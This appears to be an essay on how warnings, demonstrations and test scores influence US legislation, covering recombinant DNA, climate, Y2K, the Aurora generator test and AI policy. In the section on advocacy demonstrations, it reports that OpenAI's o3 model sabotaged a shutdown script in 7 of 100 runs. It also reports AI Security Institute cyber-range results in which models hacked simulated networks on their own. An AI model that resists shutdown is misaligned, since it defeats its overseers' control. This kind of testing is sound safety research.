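Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters with other DNA and put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague at another laboratory phoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the experiment. Within two years scientists had found much easier ways to join DNA. In July 1974 Berg and others asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards. Everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Like some warnings about AI in 2026, this one came from people doing the work.

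In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with safeguards. They were unsure how dangerous the research was. Donald Fredrickson became director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, soon after the meeting. His history of it, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), describes the biologist Sydney Brenner asking whether anyone believed the work carried "absolutely no hazard". The scientists ranked experiments by how dangerous they might be and matched each rank to a level of containment, without estimating how likely an accident was. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause.

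NIH turned the agreement into guidelines in June 1976, but they bound only federally funded scientists. Legislators wanted to cover company laboratories too. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law could not cover all the research and recommended a new law. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* counts 12 bills in that Congress. Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982) describes one proposal to stop all the research until someone had assessed the risk, and others to license laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill looked likely to create a national commission like the ones that regulated atomic energy. *Doomsday*, a 1977 report in Time magazine, described federal legislation as impending.

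The scientists then changed their minds. Roy Curtiss, one of the most cautious, tested the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* and concluded that it posed no danger to people. In June 1977 experts in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and found no good evidence for the alleged hazards. Another study indicated that simple and complex organisms exchange genes in nature, so the technique was less novel than it had seemed. In a newspaper report from the time, *Legislative the Laboratories*, Sullivan noted the irony that the bills were advancing just as some of those who had first raised the alarm decided the work could be safe. At a research conference that June, 137 delegates signed a letter to Congress against Kennedy's bill, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

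Kennedy put off action in September 1977. His bill and the main House bill each got through a full committee, but neither reached the floor. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons in its *History of the Recombinant DNA Debate*: scientists had come to think the risk was lower, they had lobbied hard against the bills, and NIH had broadened the committee that oversaw its guidelines. The journalist Victor McElheny adds in *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (Xconomy, 2015) that two House chairmen disliked each other. In June 1978 Kennedy and five other senators acknowledged that a law was unlikely and asked the health secretary to use his existing powers instead.

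Expert opinion seems to have mattered a great deal. Nobody reported an injury from an engineered organism, so changes in actual harm cannot explain why the bills appeared and then failed. But the bills would have restricted the biologists' own laboratories, and it is hard to tell how much legislators responded to the new evidence and how much to the lobbying. The evidence has at least held up. NIH relaxed its rules in stages from the end of 1978, and the accidents people had feared did not follow.

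The guidelines may have hurt the bills' chances too. Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, considered a total ban and then adopted the NIH guidelines as a local ordinance. Senators could reason that most of the research was already supervised. A workable remedy can make a law look unnecessary, even though it can also make the law easier to pass.

### Hansen's testimony on climate

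James Hansen, who ran a NASA climate research institute, testified to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee on 23 June 1988. He said he was 99% confident that the recent warming was a real trend and not natural variation, and that he could link it to the greenhouse effect with high confidence. He also showed temperature projections for three emissions scenarios. The New York Times put the story on its front page the next day.

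The testimony worked at the first few stages of legislative action. Members introduced bills, and in 1990 Congress set up a permanent programme of climate research. Governments elsewhere were also paying attention. Resources for the Future's *Negotiating agreements on global change* mentions a 1988 conference in Toronto that urged an international response, and 1989 meetings of heads of state in The Hague and Paris.

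Large cuts in emissions met more resistance in Congress. In 2009 the House passed a bill to limit emissions, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2022 Congress passed, with no Republican votes, a law that put hundreds of billions of dollars into cleaner energy. In 2025 a Republican Congress ended or shortened many of the law's tax credits.

A lack of scientific agreement in 1988 does not easily explain why Hansen's climate warning was not enough, because the Senate became more explicit about what it would not do as agreement grew. In 1988, many scientists thought Hansen was too sure that the greenhouse effect was already visible, although most expected it to warm the planet eventually. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses the research, thought that firm detection was probably at least a decade away. By 1995 it had found a "discernible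 human influence" on the climate. Two years later the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or would seriously harm the American economy.

Hansen's success in getting attention is not clean evidence for the warning view either, because he spoke during a severe drought and heat wave and was describing something he believed had already begun. Reporters and senators may have noticed the testimony because of the weather.

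### Comparing the four

| | Ozone | Year 2000 bug | Recombinant DNA | Climate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement on the danger | Disputed in 1974, stronger after the Academy reports | Strong on the fault, weak on its effects | Fell sharply in 1977 | Grew through the 1990s |
| Date | Gradual loss over decades | 1 January 2000 | None | Gradual warming over decades |
| Cost and substitutes | Other propellants available | About $100 billion, with a known repair | Cost mostly to laboratories | Cost across the whole energy system |
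| Organised opposition | CFC and aerosol companies | Little | Biologists, after they revised their estimate | Strong and lasting |
| Remedy short of a ban | End nonessential uses | Repair, with legal protection for companies | Guidelines, already in place | Several, mostly expensive |
| Result in Congress | Law in 1977, stronger law in 1990 | Laws in 1998 and 1999 | Bills failed | Major law in 2022, partly undone in 2025 |

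The fixed date of the Year 2000 bug helped by giving the Senate committee a deadline, so nobody could postpone the decision for another session. No forecast that Congress hears about AI has a date that firm. But a deadline is not essential, because Congress acted on the ozone forecast, which described a gradual loss over decades. The aerosol industry fought hard and lost, so organised opposition doesn't always win.

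Expert agreement looks closer to necessary for legislation. Congress passed laws in the two cases where the experts mostly held to their warning, and dropped its bills when the biologists withdrew their warning. The climate case shows that agreement is not enough. Cost is probably the main difference between the climate and ozone cases. Spray cans could use another gas, while coal and oil supplied most of the country's energy, and the companies and states that produced them had strong reasons to resist limits.

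The ozone and Year 2000 laws were also modest. The 1977 provisions mostly asked for research and gave an agency some power, and the two Year 2000 laws mainly protected companies from lawsuits. On this evidence, a warning can help pass a law that is popular or costs little, which has some value, but in none of these examples did Congress impose heavy costs on an unwilling industry because of a forecast alone.

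These conclusions are tentative. With five factors and only four cases, an explanation that left out any one factor could still be plausible. The factors also tend to occur together, since a problem with a cheap substitute tends to attract weaker opposition, and scientists may find it easier to agree when less money depends on the answer. As with the disasters, a list of famous cases leaves out the forecasts that legislators ignored. Ozone may also be a poor guide to other problems. DeSombre (2000) notes that most accounts treat the ozone treaties as an unqualified success, but her article is titled *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol: Particularly Remarkable, and Remarkably Particular*.

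### When the disaster does not come

When a legislator acts on a warning and the action works, the harm never appears and the warning looks like a false alarm. The Year 2000 bug is the standard example. The new year brought late Medicare payments, double billing of some credit card customers, and trouble with a spy satellite, but nothing close to a recession. It remained unclear whether the $100 billion the country had spent prevented a disaster or whether no disaster had been coming.

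The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded that the level of effort was justified. This is unsurprising, since the committee had spent nearly two years urging people to make that effort. Its report also contains evidence against the conclusion. Countries such as Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person, and the low level of disruption abroad surprised the committee. It suggested that these countries depended less on computers, that multinational companies had fixed systems there, and that many repairs came in the last two months of 1999. Late starters could also use tools and experience that the United States had already paid for. Others set their clocks back or ran equipment by hand.

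These explanations are reasonable, but not all of them support the committee's case. If some organisations could cope by setting back a clock and having extra staff on duty, then some of the American spending was probably unnecessary. But the spending also had benefits beyond protection from the bug. The US Postal Service rebuilt its computer systems, and some organisations made their first proper inventory of their systems. The Commerce Department pointed out in November 1999 that companies would eventually have made some of these investments anyway.

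One of the forecasts seems to have been badly wrong. In late 1998 and early 1999, analysts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as pumps and medical devices, to fail. Testing in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to a failure rate of 0.001%, or one in 100,000. Repairs are unlikely to account for a gap that large, so the chip forecast was probably a false alarm, though the warning about large office systems may well have been right.

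A quiet outcome can therefore mean that the danger was small or that the precautions worked, and it takes other evidence to tell which. Biologists tested the feared bacteria directly and found little danger. The world kept producing CFCs after the American aerosol ban, and ozone losses over Antarctica confirmed that the concern was justified. The evidence was even clearer in 1962, when thousands of babies injured by thalidomide in other countries showed what Frances Kelsey had prevented by keeping the drug off the American market. Countries that had prepared less for the Year 2000 bug mostly came through as well, which made the people who had prepared most look foolish.

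## The view that legislators must see it: demonstrations and test results

People who hold the third view think that a legislator who only hears a danger described will wonder whether it is real, and that seeing it settles the question. A senator who has watched a cyberattack wreck a generator, for example, doesn't need to decide which engineer to trust. In 1998 an engineer could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and let a senator watch the computer fail. Few dangers are so easy to show, which may be one reason why many warnings lead to no action.

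Measurements also help because a bill has to define what it covers, and lawyers could argue for years about whether an AI model is "dangerous". An aide can write a test score or a count of computer operations into the bill, and a regulator can check it. Demonstrations should therefore matter most when members are forming beliefs, and measurements when staff are drafting.

The history of drug law is a reason for caution about relying on demonstrations. The Food and Drug Administration's American Chamber of Horrors was one, and the bill it supported still stalled.

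### The generator in Idaho

In March 2007 researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory, working for the Department of Homeland Security, staged a cyberattack on a 27-ton generator. The Aurora test lasted three minutes and took almost a year to plan, according to MuckRock's *Aurora*. In a classified video that CNN obtained and made public that September, the generator shakes, smokes and stops.

Years before the test, President Bush's telecommunications advisers had concluded that a foreign intelligence service or terrorist group could attack the grid electronically without entering the country, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *US Video Shows Simulated Hacker Attack* (2007). Joe Weiss, a security expert quoted in the same story, had testified to Congress about such threats. The test added proof that an attacker could physically destroy equipment. In testimony published by the House Science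 Committee Democrats, the laboratory called the test "significant in proving" that vulnerability.

Within a month, a congressional panel wanted an investigation into whether electricity companies had made the fixes the government had developed, Vaas (2007) reported in *Congress*. A House subcommittee chaired by James Langevin of Rhode Island held a hearing in May 2008. According to *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities on the Electric Grid* (Mabee, 2008), it covered progress on the Aurora fixes, the federal energy regulator's legal power to require them, and whether the industry's standards body had given reliable information. The printed record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities*, also lists a follow-up survey and further written questions from Langevin.

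A law took much longer. In 2010 the House passed a bill to give the regulator emergency powers over threats to the grid, but the Senate never passed it. Congress gave similar powers to the energy secretary in a highway bill in December 2015, a few weeks before hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Congress therefore did not wait for a cyberattack to cause a blackout, but it acted eight years after the video, and many other things could have prompted the law by then.

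### The comet that hit Jupiter

Between 16 and 22 July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 struck Jupiter and left huge dark scars that astronomers could watch form. Nobody staged the impact, so it is closer to a near miss on another planet than to a demonstration. NASA's *How Historic Jupiter Comet Impact Led to Planetary Defense* calls it a wake-up call.

By August the House science committee had amended a bill to require NASA to submit a plan by February 1995 for cataloguing comets and asteroids more than a kilometre wide that cross the Earth's orbit. NASA set up a committee led by Eugene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, to write the plan. The sequence looks like clear evidence that seeing an impact persuaded Congress to act.

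Congress was interested before the comet, however. A NASA archive includes a 1991 House committee statement on the impact hazard and NASA's testimony to a House hearing in March 1993. *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999) describes Brown, a Californian who chaired the science committee for many years, as the survey's strongest supporter in Congress. The comet probably gave him a better opportunity to ask for something he already wanted.

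Congress later set a more demanding target. The House Committee on Science's *George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act* (2005) reported favourably on a bill that became law that December as part of a larger NASA act. The law required NASA to find 90% of nearby objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA had found fewer than half when a House subcommittee reviewed its progress in May 2025, according to the Space Foundation's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025). Like the 1977 ozone provisions, the asteroid laws mostly directed an agency to study something, and no industry stood to lose by them.

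### A senator's cloned voice

On 16 May 2023, Richard Blumenthal opened a Senate hearing on AI with a recording that sounded like him. It began, "Too often we have seen what happens when technology outpaces regulation," according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). ChatGPT wrote the words, and voice software trained on his Senate speeches produced the sound. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Writes US Senator’s Opening Statement for AI Hearing* (2023) reported chuckles in the room.

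Blumenthal remembered a stronger reaction. That July, he said the clip had "mesmerized and deeply frightened a lot of people", according to a transcript from his office, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He said people in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was scary, but that the idea of a machine out of control, perhaps creating a pandemic virus, held their attention. A copied voice is evidence about fraud and fake recordings, but provides almost none about loss of control or pandemic viruses. The clip may have made people more afraid of AI in general, which could help a campaign for regulation without clarifying what to regulate.

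In the same speech, Blumenthal called for a new agency, licences for high-risk developers and independent audits. He and Josh Hawley had also introduced a bill to deny AI companies the legal immunity that protects social media companies, but he credited that bill to what witnesses had said. By a later hearing, Blumenthal had a framework and hoped to present legislation by the end of the year, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. Congress had not passed a licensing law by December 2026.

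The clip is also weak evidence of persuasion because the chairman chose to play it to persuade others. An incident with the same technology drew a faster official response. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice, and within three weeks the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on robocalls covered cloned voices.

### Demonstrations by advocacy groups

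Some nonprofits now build demonstrations for officials. CivAI, for example, makes interactive ones that show how ordinary AI tools produce a fake image or a scam message aimed at a particular person. Using the official's own face or job in the example makes the danger feel more personal than a report can.

Palisade Research tests AI systems for hacking ability and for behaviour their operators did not want, and uses the results to brief policymakers. In May 2025 it reported that in 7 of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even though it had been told to allow the shutdown.

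The effects of these sessions are hard to determine because they are usually private, and a member who was impressed has little reason to say so publicly. No published study seems to have recorded lawmakers' positions before and after a session, and no enacted law clearly traces back to one.

### How a test yields a number

A demonstration can be a single successful run, while a benchmark has to specify the tasks, the number of attempts and what counts as success, and report the failures too. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, runs two kinds of test for hacking ability.

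The simpler kind of test uses separate, narrow tasks. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 of them, sorted into four levels by the experience a person would typically need. The easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security training, and the hardest required more than ten years in the field. Each model got five attempts at each task, with a cap on how much text it could process, and the score was the average success rate at each level. Ghanem (2025), an institute researcher, says in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that such tasks lack realism, have limited complexity and poorly represent defenders who might notice an attack.

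The institute therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model must break into from start to finish without human help. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a small company with about 20 machines. Staff divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. They ran each model ten times and averaged the number of steps it completed, so a model could score without finishing. Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in April 2026.

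Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, took five months to build. The National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path for the model to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12, with medians of 15.4 hours and $168.

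Legislators can use these figures because they show how fast the ability is growing and how little an attack might cost, and because they come from a government body that does not sell the model. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to hold for much longer.

### Ten to the power of 26

Despite all this testing, AI laws most often rely on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than on test scores. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a frontier model. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk.

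The attraction is that anyone with the company's records can work it out:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of training

Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together they perform 2 × 10^19 a second, so they reach 10^26 after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The company can calculate this before training starts, but it can only test the model for dangerous abilities once the model exists. Setting a bill's threshold at 10^26 operations also spares small companies, which makes the bill easier to pass.

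But operations are only a stand-in for ability, and the relationship between them changes. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, matching a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take under 4 × 10^24 three years later. Something like this has happened. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), points out that the largest Claude models may still be above 10^26.

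Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked legislators to lower the training-compute threshold to 10^25 FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish says the higher threshold alone could miss capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). David Sacks, an investor and former AI adviser to President Trump, objected in October that a draft bill with the lower threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both complaints could be right, because a threshold low enough to cover an efficient large company may also cover a less efficient small one.

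Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers compare models by another measure, how well they predict text after the first stage of training. Kaplan replies that later training can add a lot of ability without changing that figure. Three successive Claude Sonnet models predicted text about equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

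A law could require companies to produce evidence as technology changes. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as such a law, under which companies disclose how they manage risks and government bodies check their claims. This makes the definition less important, though a company below the threshold may still have nothing to disclose.

### Objections to demonstrations and scores

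People who stage a demonstration choose the conditions. After Aurora, Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Cyber Attack!* asked whether the video revealed a serious threat to the grid or "something more banal". The Zero Energy test has similar limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start.

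Testing models without safeguards is easier to defend than it sounds. The institute estimated in 2026 that models anyone can download were 4 to 7 months behind the best private ones at hacking, and users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. A test without safeguards is therefore a rough preview of what anyone may soon be able to use. The lack of defenders in the tests is a bigger weakness. In May the institute itself said that its evidence did not show how models would perform against defended company systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

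A presenter can also choose the most alarming example. Palisade found sabotaged shutdowns in seven of 100 runs, and a video of any of the 100 would be accurate. Test scores are better than a video alone at showing how often the sabotage happened, provided that the presenter gives the rate along with the video.

But laymen can struggle to interpret test scores, and specialists disagree about them. Bowley (2026), in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, calculated from the institute's April results for Mythos Preview that a human expert would do the job more cheaply, quickly and reliably. Testers can help by converting scores into hours, dollars or months, as the institute does. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on a harder network was $168, which makes Bowley's point about price difficult to maintain. A senator in April, though, would have had two conflicting interpretations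 of the same results and no obvious way to choose between them.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98%, 99.9% and 100% on three benchmarks, and a test that every new model passes cannot show which one is more dangerous. Researchers can replace the questions. The same model scored 39% on a version of the third benchmark, ExploitBench, that used software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Researchers can rebuild a test in weeks, but a statute may take years to amend, so a legislature that wants to use scores probably has to let an agency choose and update the tests.

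### Did anyone change position?

There is little direct evidence that a demonstration or score changed a legislator's position. None of these cases includes a member who doubted the danger on the record, saw a demonstration, and then voted differently. Langevin's subcommittee pressed the power industry after Aurora, but that does not show that any member had previously thought the grid was safe. Brown already wanted an asteroid survey, and Blumenthal arranged his own demonstration. The Zero Energy results are too recent to judge.

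The recombinant DNA debate is the closest case to a test changing a legislative outcome. Roy Curtiss's experiments reduced the alarm before Edward Kennedy put off his bill, though the biologists' lobbying may have mattered as much as the results.

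## The view that politics decides and evidence is chosen to fit

According to the fourth view, legislators take their positions from their party, voters, donors and the industries in their district, then look for evidence to defend them, as lawyers do for their clients. People who hold this view say it explains why it is so hard to find a legislator who changed position after a demonstration.

In *Can Congress Do Policy Analysis*, Patashnik (2019) describes Congress as "a representative assembly, not a research bureau". He writes that studies have uniformly found that analysts' reports have little independent effect on what legislators do.

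### Deciding, learning and winning arguments

In a 1979 paper, Carol Weiss, who spent years studying how the US government uses social research, described seven ways research can affect policy. According to AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, they include using research to decide what to do, to learn how to think about a problem, and to support a position already taken.

Weiss thought that research rarely settles a decision. It can do so only when officials have a well-defined choice, the authority to make it, and a question that depends on information. The findings must also be clear, arrive in time and not go against strong political interests. She called the expectation that commissioned studies would work this way "wildly optimistic". More often, learning is gradual, as ideas from research, some of them wrong, spread among informed people. When legislators have already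 taken a stand for reasons of interest or ideology, new findings are unlikely to change their minds, but people who already agree with the findings will use them. Weiss saw some value in this, since research that already has supporters has a better chance of affecting the outcome.

Weiss (1989) interviewed committee aides for *Congressional committees as users of analysis* and found that they used analysis mainly for political advantage. They also took it seriously as a warning of problems, and valued it more when they trusted the source and understood its political motives. She saw little sign that analysis led them to rethink a problem. This suggests that aides may listen to warnings about AI risks but mostly want material for arguments.

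A study published by the William T. Grant Foundation examined cases in which policymakers used research to shape how people understood an issue. In 73% of these cases, they were trying to persuade other policymakers. This supports the ammunition account, but it would be odd for them to put in so much effort if nobody could be persuaded. Some of the research probably gives allies a respectable reason for a vote they would have cast anyway, and some may sway undecided colleagues.

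### Who gets to testify

A committee chair can select evidence by choosing the witnesses. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You compiled a record of 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 and sorted the 755,540 witnesses into 18 types by employer. Executive branch officials made up 25% of witnesses, researchers at universities and think tanks 8%, and citizens without an organisation less than 3%.

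They then measured how much "analytical" information each type of witness gave, meaning statements about a policy that someone could check and find to be false. For example, "this programme cut injuries by a tenth" is analytical, but a father's account of his grief is not. Using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they calculated the share of each witness's words that were linked to analysis. They took their list of analytical words from a standard dictionary of reasoning words and from members' own information-seeking questions, then added similar words.

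Officials and researchers used the largest share of analytical words, and citizens and religious groups the smallest. Officials used 1.7 more per hundred words than citizens did, or about 32 more in testimony of average length (1,923 words). The measure is crude, because a witness can use analytical words without saying anything checkable.

Committees invite different people depending on what they want from a hearing. When they are exploring a subject without a bill, they call more officials, researchers and companies. When they are considering a bill, they call more witnesses overall, and more of them come from unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues think chairs use hearings on a bill to find out who will support it and to build a case for it. A scientist who wants to influence a law may therefore have a better chance before anyone has drafted it.

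Party control also affects who testifies. Under divided government, when the president's party does not control the House, officials' share of witnesses at legislative hearings falls by 2.6 percentage points, or 7.5% of its average. Researchers' share rises by 2 points from an average of 9.3%, and the share from within Congress rises by about 1 point. Divided government makes little difference to how many officials testify on issues that the president rarely raises in the State of the Union address.

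These effects are real but small. With ten witnesses per hearing, a drop of 2.6 points means about one fewer official every four hearings. Committees also seem to replace the officials with other experts. A chair who does this may want to keep out the other party's message, or may reasonably want a second opinion on what an agency says.

Leaders of the new Republican majority in the House had a larger effect in 1995, when they closed the Office of Technology Assessment. Ban and colleagues compared the two committees that had relied on the office most with the other committees. The two committees' share of research witnesses fell by at least 24% and stayed lower in later Congresses. They may have been unable to fill the gap with outside scientists because Congress also cut committee staff, who find and prepare witnesses.

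Party also seems to influence what officials say when they testify. For *Bureaucrats in Congress*, a 2022 draft paper, Ban, Park and You replaced their word list with human judgement. They showed online workers pairs of statements, asked which was more analytical, and trained a model on 43,000 of these comparisons. Officials gave significantly less analytical testimony under divided government, while other witnesses did not. Career civil servants and political appointees did not differ significantly. The researchers conclude that officials hold back expertise that the other party could use. Unfriendly questions could also make testimony less analytical, though the researchers adjusted for how much each committee chair tended to grandstand.

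### Which science each party cites

Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, looked at the scientific papers cited in 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 publications from ideological think tanks. Documents from Democratic-led committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-led ones. When a committee switched from Republican to Democratic control, it cited science 196 more times, on average, over the next two years. Left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to cite science as right-leaning ones.

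The parties also cited mostly different papers, with only 5 to 6% cited by both. The share is low partly because a paper with a single citation cannot have one from each party. To allow for that, the researchers shuffled the party labels while keeping the number of citations for each party and each paper the same. They found that 12 to 13% of papers would have been cited by both parties by chance. Among papers with at least two citations in committee documents, 31.1% were cited by both parties, compared with 58.7% expected by chance.

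Democrats and Republicans cited different science even when the researchers matched documents with nearly identical titles, so the gap isn't only due to the parties working on different subjects. One pair of documents, from the left-leaning Urban Institute and the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute, covered the minimum wage. Of the 62 papers they cited between them, only one appeared in both. The Urban Institute cited several papers on how the policy affects the distribution of income, while the Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on jobs. Each could have cited sound research and still given its readers an incomplete account. Alexander Furnas, discussing tariffs with Northwestern University in *Northwestern study finds science used differently by policymakers in different parties* (2025), called this kind of selection "cherry picking scientific fact".

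Trust may explain part of the difference. The researchers surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government, including congressional aides, civil servants and lobbyists. Among Democrats, 96% trusted scientists at least partly to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Complete trust was less common, at 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans.

Citations are an imperfect guide to what persuades legislators. They show what someone thought would look good in a public document, and members may have read other things. Many of the committee documents also include witnesses' prepared statements, so a citation may reflect the witness's choice of evidence more than that of the chair who invited them.

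In a follow-up study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential*, Furnas and Wang (2026) found that papers in energy, pharmacology and economics drew citations from both parties at about half the rate expected by chance. Computer science papers did so at only 20 to 25% of the expected rate. Papers that both parties cited tended to be older, more influential among scientists and less likely to be preprints (papers posted before peer review). Research on AI risk is mostly recent, and much of it first appears as preprints. But the congressional documents in the study end in 2020, before most members had taken much interest in AI, so the pattern may have changed.

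### How AI became a party issue

A new issue is a useful test of whether legislators choose evidence to fit their positions, because parties may not have a position on it yet. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, studied whether members of Congress followed public discussion of AI from 2017 to 2019. He compared 4.9 million public tweets that used the hashtag #AI with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress. When public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, a measure of its normal variation, members posted about 1.5 more tweets on AI that week, an increase of 22.4% over their average of 6.7. Members' tweets had very little effect on the public's.

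The link was almost as strong for tweets about innovation and the economy, at 20.2%, but it was not statistically significant for tweets about ethics or international competition. Schiff suggests that legislators may listen only to messages they already like, as the fourth view would predict, or that the public cared more about innovation than about risks. People who use the hashtag are also unlikely to be typical voters. Over the same three years, the share of congressional AI tweets that mentioned ethics rose from almost none to about half, so members probably picked up that concern elsewhere. Schiff warns that his method cannot prove causation. Tweets are also evidence of attention, which is the first stage toward a law.

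Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 from 44 states responded. Nearly two-thirds of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI immediately than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties disagreed more on questions about government power, the police and the military.

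| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support privacy legislation | 70% | 61% |
| Risks of personalised recommendations outweigh benefits | 53% | 48% |
| Prefer formal government regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Risks of police use outweigh benefits | 51% | 18% |
| Risks of autonomous weapons outweigh benefits | 65% | 29% |

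Only about 2% of those invited replied, and only about 43 of them were Democrats, so the smaller gaps in the table mean little.

Jacobson and colleagues also followed four AI bills that became law. They concluded that an AI bill can turn partisan because of how its sponsors define the problem, what the bill requires, who campaigns over it, or which older political fight it resembles.

Idaho's 2019 law on software that predicts whether a defendant is safe to release before trial shows how much the definition of the problem matters. Supporters first warned that the software could be racially biased. Opponents denied this or called it speculative, and one said the existing bail system was the real source of unfairness. Neither the software nor the evidence about it changed during the debate, but the bill's Republican sponsor shifted the emphasis to secrecy, arguing that nobody could see how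 the software weighed each factor. Legislators dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

A 2019 Illinois law required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent. It passed with support from both parties. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report the race of applicants, though a Republican spoke in favor of it.

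Colorado's two laws drew different supporters and opponents. In 2021 ten insurance associations opposed or sought major changes to a bill on insurers' use of AI, and twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified, and the vote split along party lines. In 2022 six academics backed a bill to restrict facial recognition, and only two witnesses opposed it. It passed with votes from Republicans, including some vocal opponents of the insurance bill. The academics may have helped persuade them, but this bill also put no burden on insurers.

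Jacobson and colleagues think the opportunity for agreement has narrowed since 2022, as people have come to associate AI with issues that already divide the parties. Because they studied only bills that passed, they could not tell how often partisanship had stopped a bill from passing.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies sometimes lobby for regulation. A trade association for bail insurers helped draft Idaho's law because its members would have lost business if software got more defendants released without bail. AI developers were less organised at first. One of the two witnesses against Colorado's facial recognition bill came from Clearview AI, which sells the technology and had little experience of lobbying.

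Their lobbying has since become more coordinated, according to Jacobson and colleagues. Clients paid almost $130 million for AI lobbying in Washington in 2025.

Campaign money puts pressure on legislators more directly. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments. It campaigns against what its backers see as excessive AI regulation, especially by individual states. That November it named its first target, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The cryptocurrency industry had set a precedent in 2024, when its committees spent about $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod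 Brown of Ohio.

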